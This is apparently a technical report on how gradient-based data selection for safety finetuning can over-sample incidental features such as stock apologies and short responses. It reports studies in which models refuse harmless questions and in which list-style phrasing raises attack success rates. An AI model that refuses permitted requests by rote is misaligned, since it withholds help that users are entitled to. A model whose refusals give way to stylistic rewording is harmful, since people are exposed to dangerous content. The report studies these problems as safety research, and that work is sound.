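# Selection effects when safety finetuning data is chosen by gradient alignment with target behavior

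## What is gradient-aligned data selection, and what is a selection effect?

Gradient-aligned data selection is a way to choose training examples for a language model. A developer starts with a large *candidate pool* of possible training examples and a much smaller *target set* that shows a wanted or unwanted behavior. For each candidate, a program estimates how training on it would change the model and compares that change with the one the target set would produce. Candidates that would push the model in the same direction as the target set get high scores. The developer can then train on the high-scoring candidates or, if the target set shows unwanted behavior, remove them.

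A selection effect is a distortion in a sample caused by how the sample was drawn. For example, an afternoon survey by landline will over-represent a city's retired people. In data selection, the distortion can come from features that the target examples share besides the desired behavior. Good refusals of dangerous requests may also share a length, a layout or a stock apology. If the score rewards those features too, they will be over-represented in the selected data, and the trained model may come to depend on them and fail where they are absent.

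A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by giving a probability to every possible next token. *Supervised finetuning* takes a model already trained on a large amount of general text and trains it further on instructions paired with written responses. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) calls this a standard stage in building such models. For each pair, the training program computes a *loss*, which is high when the model gives low probability to the written response. The usual loss averages the negative logarithm of each response token's probability, so a token with probability one half contributes 0.69, and a token with probability one in a hundred contributes 4.6.

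The *gradient* of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter in the model, showing how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, so an example's gradient describes how training on it would update the model. For this reason, *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients rather than the text of examples to look for data that weakens safety. Two examples with very different text can still produce similar updates. *Gradient alignment* is the degree of similarity between those updates, measured by a dot product or a cosine.

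Safety finetuning is the same procedure applied to harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) write its objective as a weighted sum, with weight α on the loss for harmful requests with refusals and 1 − α on the loss for ordinary requests with helpful answers. Raising α makes the model harder to attack but often less reliable on other tasks.

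Data pools are large and mixed, and training on a selected subset can produce a better model than training on everything. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known gradient method for instruction data, scored about 270,000 examples against target sets of 9 to 285 examples and kept the top 5%, which often gave a better model than the full pool did. The automated system in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, which chooses its own selection strategy, beat the full pool in 12 of 18 settings with subsets of 10,000 examples. Safety data is also worth selecting because, as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) notes, good safety examples are expensive and often need manual curation, and adding too many led models to reject harmless questions.

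The benefits are less certain when the data pool is large. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang et al., 2025) tested selection from pools of up to 5.8 million examples and found that many recent methods did worse than random selection. On a smaller pool of 200,000, LESS beat a random sample balanced across sources, averaging 44.2 over seven benchmarks against 42.2. The researchers did not run LESS on the full pool because it would have taken too much compute.

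### A target set of apologetic refusals

Suppose a developer wants a model that refuses harmful requests and has a pool of 200,000 instruction examples from many sources. The target set holds twenty good refusals, all of them short, apologetic and free of lists or headings because one person wrote them in an afternoon.

The *core feature* of these examples is that the response withholds help because the request is harmful, which makes it safe wherever people use the model. Brevity, apology and plain layout are *incidental features*, which accompany this behavior in the target set but need not do so elsewhere. The pool contains every combination of these features.

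| Candidate in the pool | Refuses because of harm | Manner of the target set |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line apology declining to help with a burglary | Yes | Yes |
| A long refusal with numbered reasons and safer options | Yes | No |
| "Sorry, I have no live weather data." | No | Yes |
| A recipe with headings and steps | No | No |

Training on any of the twenty target refusals would make the model more likely to open with an apology and stop soon after. It would also strengthen whatever in the model connects a harmful request with a refusal. The average gradient of the target set mixes these effects, and the set can't be used to separate them because every target example produces both. So the weather apology might outscore the long refusal with numbered reasons. The *selector*, the whole procedure that scores candidates and decides which to keep, would then fill the training set with short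 apologies and leave out some of the examples that connect harmful requests with refusals.

Both of those candidates are *conflicting examples* because the core and incidental features disagree in them. Together they could teach a model to tell the two features apart, but keeping only the weather apology would make them harder to tell apart. The thought experiment shows only that the target set cannot prevent gradients from ranking candidates this way. Whether real gradients do so has to be tested by experiment.

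This case resembles real data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, sampled a widely used safety dataset and found that most of its refusals open with a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and continue with an explanation. They then trained four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B trained on both the statement and the explanation answered 39% of the questions in XSTest-Safe, a collection of harmless questions worded like harmful ones. It declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Trained on the explanation alone, it answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test but rose from 2% to 6% on another, so the gain in helpfulness may come with a small loss of safety.

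In one variant, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase with no refusal in it, in front of every explanation, and the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. A fixed opening was enough to cause most of the drop. When they replaced the single stock refusal with fifteen different wordings, the model answered 55%, still well short of 71%.

The wording of requests can cause the same problem. Xue and colleagues removed the harm from harmful training requests and left the rest unchanged. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. Before safety finetuning, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the edited requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and when ordinary helpful answers made up 80% of the training weight, it still refused 71%.

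Both experiments manipulated the training data directly instead of using a gradient selector. They measure how much worse the results are when a model is trained on refusals with a uniform manner or narrow wording, regardless of how the data came to be that way. They don't show whether gradient alignment would produce such data.

### Four distributions

This report distinguishes four groups of examples. The *pool* contains the examples available for selection. The *target set* contains the examples the developer provides to represent the target behavior. The *selected set* contains the examples the selector chooses from the pool for training. The *deployment distribution* is the range of situations in which people will use the trained model, together with the correct responses in those situations.

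*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) formally defines the task as choosing a subset of size B, the *budget*, from a pool of N examples so that a model trained only on that subset has the lowest expected loss on the target task. The target task is unavailable during selection, so the selector tries to minimize loss on a small query set drawn from the same distribution. Ivison and colleagues also assume that the query examples come from the distribution on which they will test the model, or at least reflect it. This is easy to arrange for a benchmark, because the developer can set aside a few of its questions, but harder for safety. Twenty refusals written in an afternoon are not a random sample of the dangerous requests that a public chatbot will receive, and they are even less representative of the good ways to answer them.

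A difference between the selected set and the pool is not a fault in itself, because selection is meant to produce one. If refusals make up 1% of the pool and 30% of the selected set, the selector has done what the developer asked. In *Selection Bias and Self-selection*, the economist James Heckman (1990) writes that selection bias arises when a rule other than simple random sampling draws from the population that is "the object of interest". The developer's population of interest is deployment, not the pool.

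By that standard, the apologetic selection is biased if nearly all its apologies appear in refusals, because in deployment a good reply to a complaint about a late parcel also begins with an apology. It is also biased if it lacks the long, structured refusals that some conversations need. Even the 30% share of refusals might be wrong if it produces a model that refuses harmless questions. Finding these problems requires at least a rough idea of where people will use the model, because comparing the selection with the pool cannot reveal them.

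### What "spurious" means

Researchers often call incidental features *spurious correlates* or *shortcuts*. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when there is no causal link between the two variables, but machine learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), does social harm (28%), or is something a human would not use (18%). Some papers contained more than one of these complaints.

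A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Tides and moonlight vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but Bell and Wang point out that it is stable enough to be useful for prediction. Their sharper criticism is that papers that appeal to generalization seldom specify *which* new data a correlation must hold in. The choice matters because no correlation holds in every conceivable distribution. For safety finetuning, the natural choice is deployment data, so an incidental feature here means one whose link with safe behavior need not hold in deployment.

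Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. In a standard example from research on shortcuts, a model classifying photographs of landbirds and waterbirds may rely on the water in the background instead of the bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to recognize habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those introduced by sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. It attributes all of the second kind to selection bias. The correlation between apologizing and refusing could be of both kinds, because writers of safety data do tend to apologize, and a selector working from twenty apologetic examples could strengthen the correlation already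 in the pool.

Incidental features of a request, such as its style, can affect whether a model refuses it. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed phrases such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful queries. These phrases have no bearing on whether a query is harmful, but 32 of 36 models had a higher *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, when they were present. One Mistral model refused the bare query "chemical warfare agents" but complied with a request to list them. Finetuning on harmless examples in one style also made a model more likely to answer harmful requests in that style. Similarly, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) had found in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that lists are common among the harmless examples that reduce refusals most.

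A gradient measures how an example affects the model, not whether the example should count as harmful. If a list format really does weaken refusals, a selector that picks out lists has detected a real influence on the model. This becomes a problem when the influence is specific to the target examples and the developer assumes it is general.

### Keeping the best-aligned and removing the worst

LESS keeps the few candidates that align best with desired behavior. Reddy and colleagues instead removed the examples that aligned best with unwanted behavior. They started with Tulu 3, a public finetuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients aligned most closely with a target set of 43,469 unsafe responses. A Qwen model trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of 37% under one standard attack, compared with 47.7% for the same model trained on the whole dataset.

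Selecting a small share of the pool to keep can over-sample a feature far more than filtering out a small share can. The *enrichment ratio* of a feature is its share of the selected examples divided by its share of the pool, so apologies that make up 4% of the pool and 30% of the selection have a ratio of 7.5. If a procedure keeps 5% of the pool, the ratio for a rare feature can reach 20, but if it keeps 80%, the ratio can't exceed 1.25. Removing the other 20% can, however, eliminate any feature found in less than a fifth of the pool. If the unsafe target responses were all written as numbered steps, the filter might also remove recipes and assembly instructions, leaving the model few harmless examples in that format. An audit should therefore look first for over-represented features when a procedure selects examples to keep, and for missing features when it selects examples to remove.

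Experiments still need to test whether selection by gradient alignment over-samples incidental features, and whether a model trained on the selected data behaves worse in situations unlike the target examples. Counting features in the selected data can answer the first question without any training. The second requires trained models, a comparison with a random selection of the same size, and test cases in which the manner and the reason do not occur together. The first answer does not determine the second, because a selector could over-sample apologies without doing harm if enough conflicting examples remain. It could also keep apologies at exactly their share of the pool and still yield a model that refuses by rote, because the pool itself already encouraged this. Few studies measure both over-sampling and behavior. Those that label the shortcuts in advance have mostly pruned their data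 by other scores, and studies of gradient alignment in language models have seldom labelled the shortcuts.

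## How does the selector score and choose examples?

A gradient selector scores every candidate example, then applies a rule to the scores to choose the training set. The score comes from a short calculation about a single training step.

### Deriving the score

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss, z for a candidate and z′ for a target example. One step of gradient descent on z moves the parameters from θ to

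θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on z′ changes almost in a straight line along it. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the line as exactly straight:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

Putting the first equation into the second gives the amount by which a step on z lowers the loss on z′:

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ)

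The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. In a model with two parameters, a candidate gradient of (3, −1) and a target gradient of (2, 1) have a dot product of 6 − 1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on the candidate would lower the target's loss by about 0.05. A candidate with the opposite gradient, (−3, 1), would raise it by the same amount.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this result in TracIn, a method for explaining a trained model's predictions by finding the training examples that most affected them. Ideally, TracIn would add up the fall in the target's loss at every step that used z, but this would require replaying the whole training run. Instead, it calculates η times the dot product at a few saved copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and adds up the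 results.

The approximation worked well in small image models. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual ones. In another test, the researchers gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of photographs and ranked every photograph by its influence on its own loss, an influence that tends to be high for mislabelled examples. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. The ranking varied with the checkpoint used. An early checkpoint placed more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one placed more mislabelled trucks there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only some checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

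TracIn can also score an example that the model never trained on. The score estimates what would have happened if the model had trained on that example at each checkpoint. Data selection relies on this use because the developer wants the scores before deciding what to train on.

The score estimates an effect on the loss of the target text, which is not quite an effect on behavior. Xia and colleagues found that lower loss on the target examples did not always lead to higher accuracy on the task.

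### What influence functions add

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, address a different question: how would the loss on z′ change if the training set had given z slightly more weight and training had then run to completion? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique to modern machine learning. Their formula is

influence of z on the loss of z′ = −∇ℓ(z′; θ) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

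A negative value means that z helps. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which a change raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly. TracIn leaves out the inverse Hessian.

Koh and Liang tested the effect of removing the Hessian from the influence formula, using a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, the formula scored every 7 in the training data as helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7 and every 1 as harmful, although many of the 7s were actually harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative dot product, and the sign of each score depended only on the labels. This classifier is much simpler than a language model, but the example shows that a plain dot product can favor general resemblance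 where the full formula would not.

The selector leaves out the Hessian mainly because of its size. With 135 million trainable parameters, the number LESS uses for a 7-billion-parameter model, the Hessian would have about 18 quadrillion entries. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) adds that the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks often lack, and that their Hessian may not have an inverse. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian and add a correction to make it invertible.

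Garima and colleagues also object that influence functions estimate the effect of deleting an example. If a dataset contains two near-identical examples, deleting one may change nothing, so each looks unimportant even if the pair matters a great deal. The first-order score has the opposite weakness. As Xia and colleagues acknowledge, it ranks both copies equally highly, as if the second would help as much as the first. A selector that relies on this score can therefore fill its selection with near-copies.

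### LESS step by step

LESS adapts TracIn to choosing instruction data. This is circular, because the scores depend on checkpoints from the training run, and those checkpoints depend on the data the scores are supposed to select. To get around this, LESS first trains the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes (the *warm-up*), saving a checkpoint after each pass. It then scores the whole pool at those four checkpoints.

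The warm-up makes a large difference. Data chosen with gradients from an untuned Llama 2 model gave an average of 46.2 on three benchmarks, hardly better than the 46.0 from random data. The average rose to 49.3 after a warm-up on 5% of the pool and 50.5 after a warm-up on the whole pool. Skipping the warm-up also required leaving out the optimizer correction described below, so the comparison between runs with and without a warm-up changes two things at once. Using gradients from one checkpoint instead of four gave 47.8.

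*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) trained Llama 2 on 10,000 examples and compared gradients every ten steps. The gradient directions changed substantially at first and then settled quickly, so a short warm-up should be enough to get past the unstable phase. *ClusterUCB* (2025) describes an alternative in which the scores are recomputed and examples chosen again after each period of training. This tracks changes in the model more closely but repeats the most computationally intensive part of the work.

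Next, LESS reduces the number of parameters by training with LoRA, which freezes the original model and adds small trainable matrices to its layers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, LESS then computes gradients for only the 135 million trainable parameters, just under 2% of the total.

The derivation above assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with an optimizer called Adam. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This keeps parameters with consistently large gradients from dominating the update. LESS replaces the candidate's gradient with the update Adam would make, using the running averages from the warm-up. It leaves the target's gradient unchanged, because that gradient describes the slope of the loss rather than a training step. When Xia and colleagues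 used the whole pool for the warm-up, correcting for Adam raised the average score from 49.7 to 50.5, a smaller gain than the warm-up brought.

Even 135 million numbers per example are too many to store for a large pool, so LESS shortens each gradient to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s. Such random projections approximately preserve the dot products between gradients if the shortened lists are long enough. In the researchers' tests, the average score was 48.4 with lists of 1,024 numbers and 49.7 with lists of 8,192.

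LESS then compares each candidate with the target set. If the target set has natural divisions, such as the 57 subjects in the knowledge test MMLU, LESS averages the target gradients within each division, or *subtask*. The score of candidate z for subtask j is

score(z, j) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(tᵢⱼ, uᵢ(z))

where i runs over the four checkpoints, tᵢⱼ is the average target gradient and uᵢ(z) is the Adam update for the candidate. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both lists of numbers, so it measures only whether they point the same way. For ηᵢ, LESS uses the average learning rate during each pass. The actual learning rate falls as training goes on, so using it would favor candidates that happened to come up early.

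The candidate's final score is its highest score on any subtask, and LESS keeps the top 5% of the pool. A candidate can therefore qualify by being useful for just one subject or language. This benefit depends on how the developer divides the target set into subtasks. If the twenty apologetic refusals from the earlier example form a single subtask, LESS compares every candidate with their average, and a refusal that differed from the rest would have only one-twentieth of the weight in that average.

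A model can be trained on data selected with a different model, although an example's score depends partly on which model computes it. Data selected with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also worked for a larger Llama 2 and for Mistral, a model from a different family. But when data for Llama 2 was selected with much smaller Pythia models, two of the three selections did worse than a random sample and the third did only 0.3 points better.

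### Why the plain dot product prefers short responses

LESS uses the cosine instead of the dot product because the dot product favors short responses. The loss of an example is an average over the tokens of its response, so its gradient is an average too, and Xia and colleagues found that this average tends to be larger for shorter responses. A larger gradient gives a larger dot product, so a short response can outrank a long one whose gradient aligns better with the target gradient.

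The researchers selected data both ways and measured the results. The table gives the average length of the selected data in tokens and the benchmark score of a Llama 2 model trained on it.

| Target benchmark | Random selection | Plain dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (answers are single letters) | 105 tokens; 46.5 | 11 tokens; 47.3 | 15 tokens; 50.2 |
| TyDiQA (answers are short extracts from a passage) | 105 tokens; 52.7 | 20 tokens; 52.3 | 44 tokens; 56.2 |
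| BBH (answers include reasoning) | 105 tokens; 38.9 | 19 tokens; 37.4 | 101 tokens; 41.5 |

When the selector scored examples with the plain dot product, it chose short ones whatever the target was, and its selections did worse than a random sample on two of the three benchmarks. This is direct evidence that the score can make a real gradient selector over-sample a feature the developer never asked for.

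It is less clear why the gradient shrinks with length. Xia and colleagues suggest that each token's gradient may combine a signal common to the whole response with random noise that averages out as the response gets longer. They doubt that this fully explains the effect, because the tokens in a text are related, so their noise would not be independent. *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a study of how to choose a model to learn from, suggests that long responses contain a larger share of unimportant tokens that add little to the gradient. It found that the gradient's size falls roughly as 1/log T for a response of T tokens. At that rate, a 10-token response would have a gradient three times as large as a 1,000-token response, and would score three times as high if both gradients pointed in the same direction.

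*LearnAlign* (2025) reports the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own responses and receives rewards for good ones. Plain gradient matching again chose examples with much shorter responses and produced a weaker model.

The clearest case of length bias in safety data is in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which scores examples by how much they would damage a model's safety. Before the researchers corrected for gradient size, the 1,000 highest-risk examples had the shortest responses, averaging 12 tokens. The researchers then sorted the same dataset by length alone and trained a model on each group. Attack success rates showed no consistent relationship with length, and a group averaging three tokens had the lowest rate, 1.8%.

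*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also notes that a few outlying examples can have gradients so large that the dot product exaggerates their influence on everything. Garima and colleagues had the same problem and filtered out misclassified examples because they kept appearing as strong influences on unrelated predictions. The cosine removes the advantage of a large gradient, whatever the cause. It also discards real information, because a candidate the model has almost nothing left to learn from can score as high as one that would change the model substantially.

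Selection still depends on length after normalizing. In the table, cosine selects longer examples when the target answers are longer, across targets ranging from single letters to worked reasoning. Short data may be more useful for a test with short answers, or the direction of the gradient may carry information about length. The experiment can't separate these explanations. *TRIM* (2025) reports that LESS still favored shorter examples when choosing data for school mathematics problems, with an average of 323 tokens against 446 for TRIM's token-by-token method. This compares LESS with another selector, not with the pool, so it is unclear how much of the gap is bias.

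In the example of the twenty refusals, a plain dot product would give the one-line apologies an advantage because of the size of their gradients. Cosine similarity removes that advantage, but not any advantage they get from resembling the target set.

### Scoring against two target sets

He and colleagues were looking for harmless examples that weaken refusals, and they compared each candidate with two sets of examples at once. One contained ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other contained the same ten requests with safe answers. If h is the average gradient of the harmful answers, s the average gradient of the safe ones and g(z) the candidate's gradient, the two-sided score is

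score(z) = g(z) · h − g(z) · s = g(z) · (h − s)

The selector normalizes the gradients first because scores from unnormalized gradients also favored short sequences. The researchers added the safe set after finding that similarity to harmful answers alone ranked the pool badly.

Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful answers and 0.28 to the safe ones, and another has similarities of 0.15 and −0.05. The one-sided score ranks the first higher. The two-sided score ranks the second higher, by 0.20 to 0.02, because the first is almost equally similar to both sets. Its similarity to the harmful answers probably reflects something the two sets have in common.

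Using the same requests in both sets is a useful control because anything the requests contribute equally to h and s, such as a shared topic, cancels in the subtraction. But the answers differ in more than their harmfulness. The harmful ones comply in detail, while the safe ones decline or explain why they are declining, and any regular incidental difference in layout, length or opening words also remains in h − s.

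He et al. also computed gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response, because those tokens often reveal whether a model is refusing. Stock apologies usually appear there, so this may sharpen the signal for refusal but also make the score more sensitive to one particular wording of it.

### Scoring nearly a million examples

Computing gradients for LESS's pool of about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on a single A100 GPU. Reddy and colleagues processed the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight newer H100s, using a method they call SimpleLoRIF. This took less time partly because they used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the one in LESS, and partly because they computed and stored less for each example.

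In each layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, the gradient is also a table. For every token, training produces one list of numbers going into the layer and another coming back from the loss, and the gradient is the sum over tokens of the products of these lists. SimpleLoRIF shrinks both lists to 32 numbers with random projections before multiplying them, so it never has to build the full gradient. The result is a table of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. It then approximates this table by the product of just two lists, u and v, and stores those 64 numbers. The similarity between examples x and y is

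similarity(x, y) = Σ (u(x) · u(y)) × (v(x) · v(y))

with the sum running over layers. This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients, but the program doesn't have to reconstruct either of them.

The largest saving in computation came from using only the last four of the model's *transformer blocks*, the repeated units that make up a language model. Gradients are computed backward from the output, so the program can stop after four blocks. Reddy and colleagues tested the effect by predicting which mathematics questions a model would newly get right after training. They measured the *AUC*, here the probability that a randomly chosen newly solved question scores higher than a randomly chosen question that was not newly solved. Guessing gives 0.5. Using four blocks gave 0.684, using two gave 0.65, and using six or eight added little. The score therefore carries some information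 about individual examples but is often wrong, so a filter has to rely on it being right on average over a large pool.

SimpleLoRIF is a simplified version of an earlier method, LoRIF, that omits LoRIF's correction for curvature. Reddy and colleagues argued that they didn't need the correction because they were only ranking the examples, not accurately estimating each one's effect. That argument is incomplete because curvature can also change the ranking, as it did with Koh and Liang's digits. The resulting filter reduced attack success rates, which is better support for leaving the correction out.

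To build that filter, the researchers grouped the unsafe target responses into clusters and compared each candidate with its nearest cluster. As with the maximum in LESS, a candidate could score highly by resembling one kind of unsafe response. In six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3, the examples they removed were 20% to 40% shorter than those they kept, while in the other five the difference was small or reversed. Length alone can't explain the ranking, although it may have contributed in some parts of the data.

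### Learning the weights instead

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for each example in the pool instead of calculating a score from gradients. It chooses the weights so that a model trained on the weighted pool will have a low loss on a separate set of safe examples. This is a *bilevel* problem, because training the model is itself an optimization problem that must be solved for each choice of weights.

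SEAL approximates the solution by training two copies of a model side by side, one on the weighted pool and the safe examples, the other on the weighted pool alone. It lowers an example's weight when the first copy has a higher loss on it than the second, because fitting the safe data has made that example harder to fit, and raises the weight when the first copy's loss is lower. At the end, it ranks the pool by weight and keeps a chosen percentage from the top.

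SEAL resembles gradient alignment early in training, when the main difference between the two copies is a small step on the safe examples. By the Taylor expansion above, that step lowers the loss of a pool example in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the safe examples. SEAL therefore begins with much the same signal as TracIn. As training continues, it can also account for interactions between examples, including whether one has become redundant. It still depends on the safe examples to represent safety, and if they all share a style, SEAL may lower the weight of examples that conflict only with that style.

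Shen and colleagues also offer a version that saves memory by leaving out the second copy. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly, and lowers weights according to the first copy's loss alone. An example can then lose weight either because it conflicts with the safe data or because it is hard to fit.

### From scores to a training set

After comparing the candidates with the target set, the selector needs a rule for choosing among them. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* separates this rule from how examples are represented, and shows that either can be changed without the other. Suppose a target set contains one short apology and one long refusal with reasons, the selector can choose two examples, and the similarities are as follows.

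| Candidate | Similarity to the short apology | Similarity to the long refusal |
|---|---|---|
| First short apology | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Second short apology | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Long refusal with reasons | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Recipe | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The simplest rule, *top-k*, scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example and keeps the k candidates with the highest scores. Here it would choose the two apologies, because 0.90 and 0.85 both exceed 0.60, and one of the two target examples would have no close match in the selected set. LESS uses a version of this rule that compares candidates with subtask averages instead of single target examples.

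*Round-robin* selection goes through the target examples in turn, takes the best remaining candidate for each, and repeats until it has used up the budget. It would choose the first apology and the long refusal. With twenty target examples and a budget of 1,000, each target would get fifty selections, regardless of how similar its matches were. This ensures that an unusual target example gets its share of the selections, but it also forces the selector to take poor matches if the pool has nothing better.

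*Optimal transport* gives each target example an equal amount of mass and distributes it among the candidates, with a penalty that rises with distance. The selector keeps the candidates that receive the most mass. One shortcut splits each target example's mass equally among its nearest candidates. A refinement gives less to candidates in crowded regions, so that a hundred near-identical apologies don't each receive as much as a distinctive refusal. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* introduces *unbalanced* optimal transport, which doesn't require all the mass to be distributed and can therefore ignore outliers. This helps when the outlier is a mislabelled target example, but the only long refusal in a set of apologies may be the one that shows the model it doesn't have to apologize.

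No single rule was best in every test, and none can supply variety that the target set lacks. If all twenty target refusals are short and apologetic, round-robin selection will pick fifty candidates for each, but these may all be of the same kind.

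## Why might the ranking favour incidental features?

An incidental feature that all the target examples share can decide the ranking, as a classifier with two weights illustrates. The scores, percentages and step counts calculated from it below are this report's own illustrations. The theorems and experiments attributed to named works are published, but most concern training rather than selection.

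### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier decides whether to refuse a request (y = +1) or help with it (y = −1). The core feature is whether the request is harmful. The incidental feature is whether it contains an alarming word such as "kill" or "bomb".

In an *agreeing* example, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a bread recipe, both features point to the right decision. In a *conflicting* example, the incidental feature points to the wrong one. For instance, a model should answer "How do I kill a frozen program?" despite the alarming word, and should refuse a polite request for a stranger's medical records even though it contains no alarming words.

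Let a be the size of the core feature and b the size of the incidental one, with u = +1 for an agreeing example and u = −1 for a conflicting one. If the classifier gives the features weights w₁ and w₂, its *margin* on an example is

M = a w₁ + u b w₂

The decision is right when M is positive. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)), and its gradient is −(a, ub) / (1 + e^M). Before training, both weights are zero, so M is zero and the gradient is −½(a, ub).

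Let m be the average of u over the target set. It is 1 if every target example agrees, 0.9 if nineteen of twenty agree, and 0 if half do. The average target gradient is −½(a, mb), and its dot product with a candidate's gradient is

score = (a² + b²um) / 4

All candidates show the core feature equally strongly, so the core term, a², is the same for each and only the incidental feature can change the ranking. Any m above zero puts every agreeing candidate ahead of every conflicting one. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, agreeing candidates score 0.81 and conflicting ones −0.31 when m = 1, and 0.31 and 0.19 when m = 0.1. Ranking by cosine gives the same order because all the candidate gradients have the same length.

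The negative score is accurate because training on the question about the frozen program would raise the loss on the target set. It would make the classifier rely less on alarming words, and in that set relying on them always gives the right answer. The mistake is treating the target set as a fair sample of deployment.

A language model has many features, and their gradients overlap, but to the extent that the gradient separates into perpendicular parts, the dot product is a sum with one term for each feature. A stock apology adds its own term, although it belongs to the response rather than the request. Each term grows with the square of the feature's gradient size, so an incidental feature that produces twice as large a gradient has four times the effect on the ranking.

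### Why keeping fewer examples makes the skew worse

Real scores also vary for reasons unrelated to these two features. Suppose this variation follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. The strength of the preference then depends on the gap between the groups' average scores, b²m/2, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If a fraction q of the pool agrees and the gap is d, the agreeing share of the candidates above a cutoff c is

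q T(c − d) / [q T(c − d) + (1 − q) T(c)]

where T(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

The table shows the percentage of selected examples that agree. In the pool, 60% of examples agree, and there is enough noise that a target set in which every example agrees gives a gap of 1.6.

| Target set of 16 | Gap | Keep top 5% | Keep top 20% | Keep top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
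| All 16 agree | 1.6 | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| 12 agree | 0.8 | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| 9 agree | 0.2 | 69% | 67% | 64% |

A stricter cutoff increases the skew because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster the further it is from the mean. With a gap of 1.6, if the selector keeps half the pool, 73% of agreeing candidates and 16% of conflicting ones pass. If it keeps 5%, about 8% of agreeing candidates and 0.14% of conflicting ones pass.

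This loss can be hard to see in the enrichment ratio. If the share of examples that agree with the pattern rises from 60% to 99%, the enrichment ratio is only 1.65, but the share that conflicts with it falls from 40% to about 1%. An audit should therefore also count the conflicting examples.

The amount of amplification depends on the shape of the noise. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, about 94% of the top 5% would agree at the same gap, and a stricter cutoff would not increase that share. Real score distributions may have either shape.

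If the developer instead discards the top 20%, a gap of 1.6 lowers the agreeing share only from 60% to about 51%, but the same gap lowers the share of a feature found in 15% of the pool to about 6%.

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, describe this kind of shift for selectors in general. They treat selection as weighting each example, with a weight of zero for rejected examples. The average of any feature then changes whenever the weights correlate with that feature. They also show an upper limit on the resulting change in behavior for one small training step. The limit depends on how far the mix of features has shifted, how strongly each group of examples changes the parameters, and how much those parameters affect behavior. It assumes that examples with the same feature have similar gradients.

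Their experiments used selectors based on loss, quality and diversity, not gradient alignment. With the quality selector, a combined measure of behavioral change relative to random selection was 0.52 when it kept 1% of the pool and 0.25 when it kept 25%. The other selectors showed the same trend. These results support the idea that small budgets have larger side effects, but do not show how large the effects would be with a gradient selector.

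### What the classifier learns from a skewed selection

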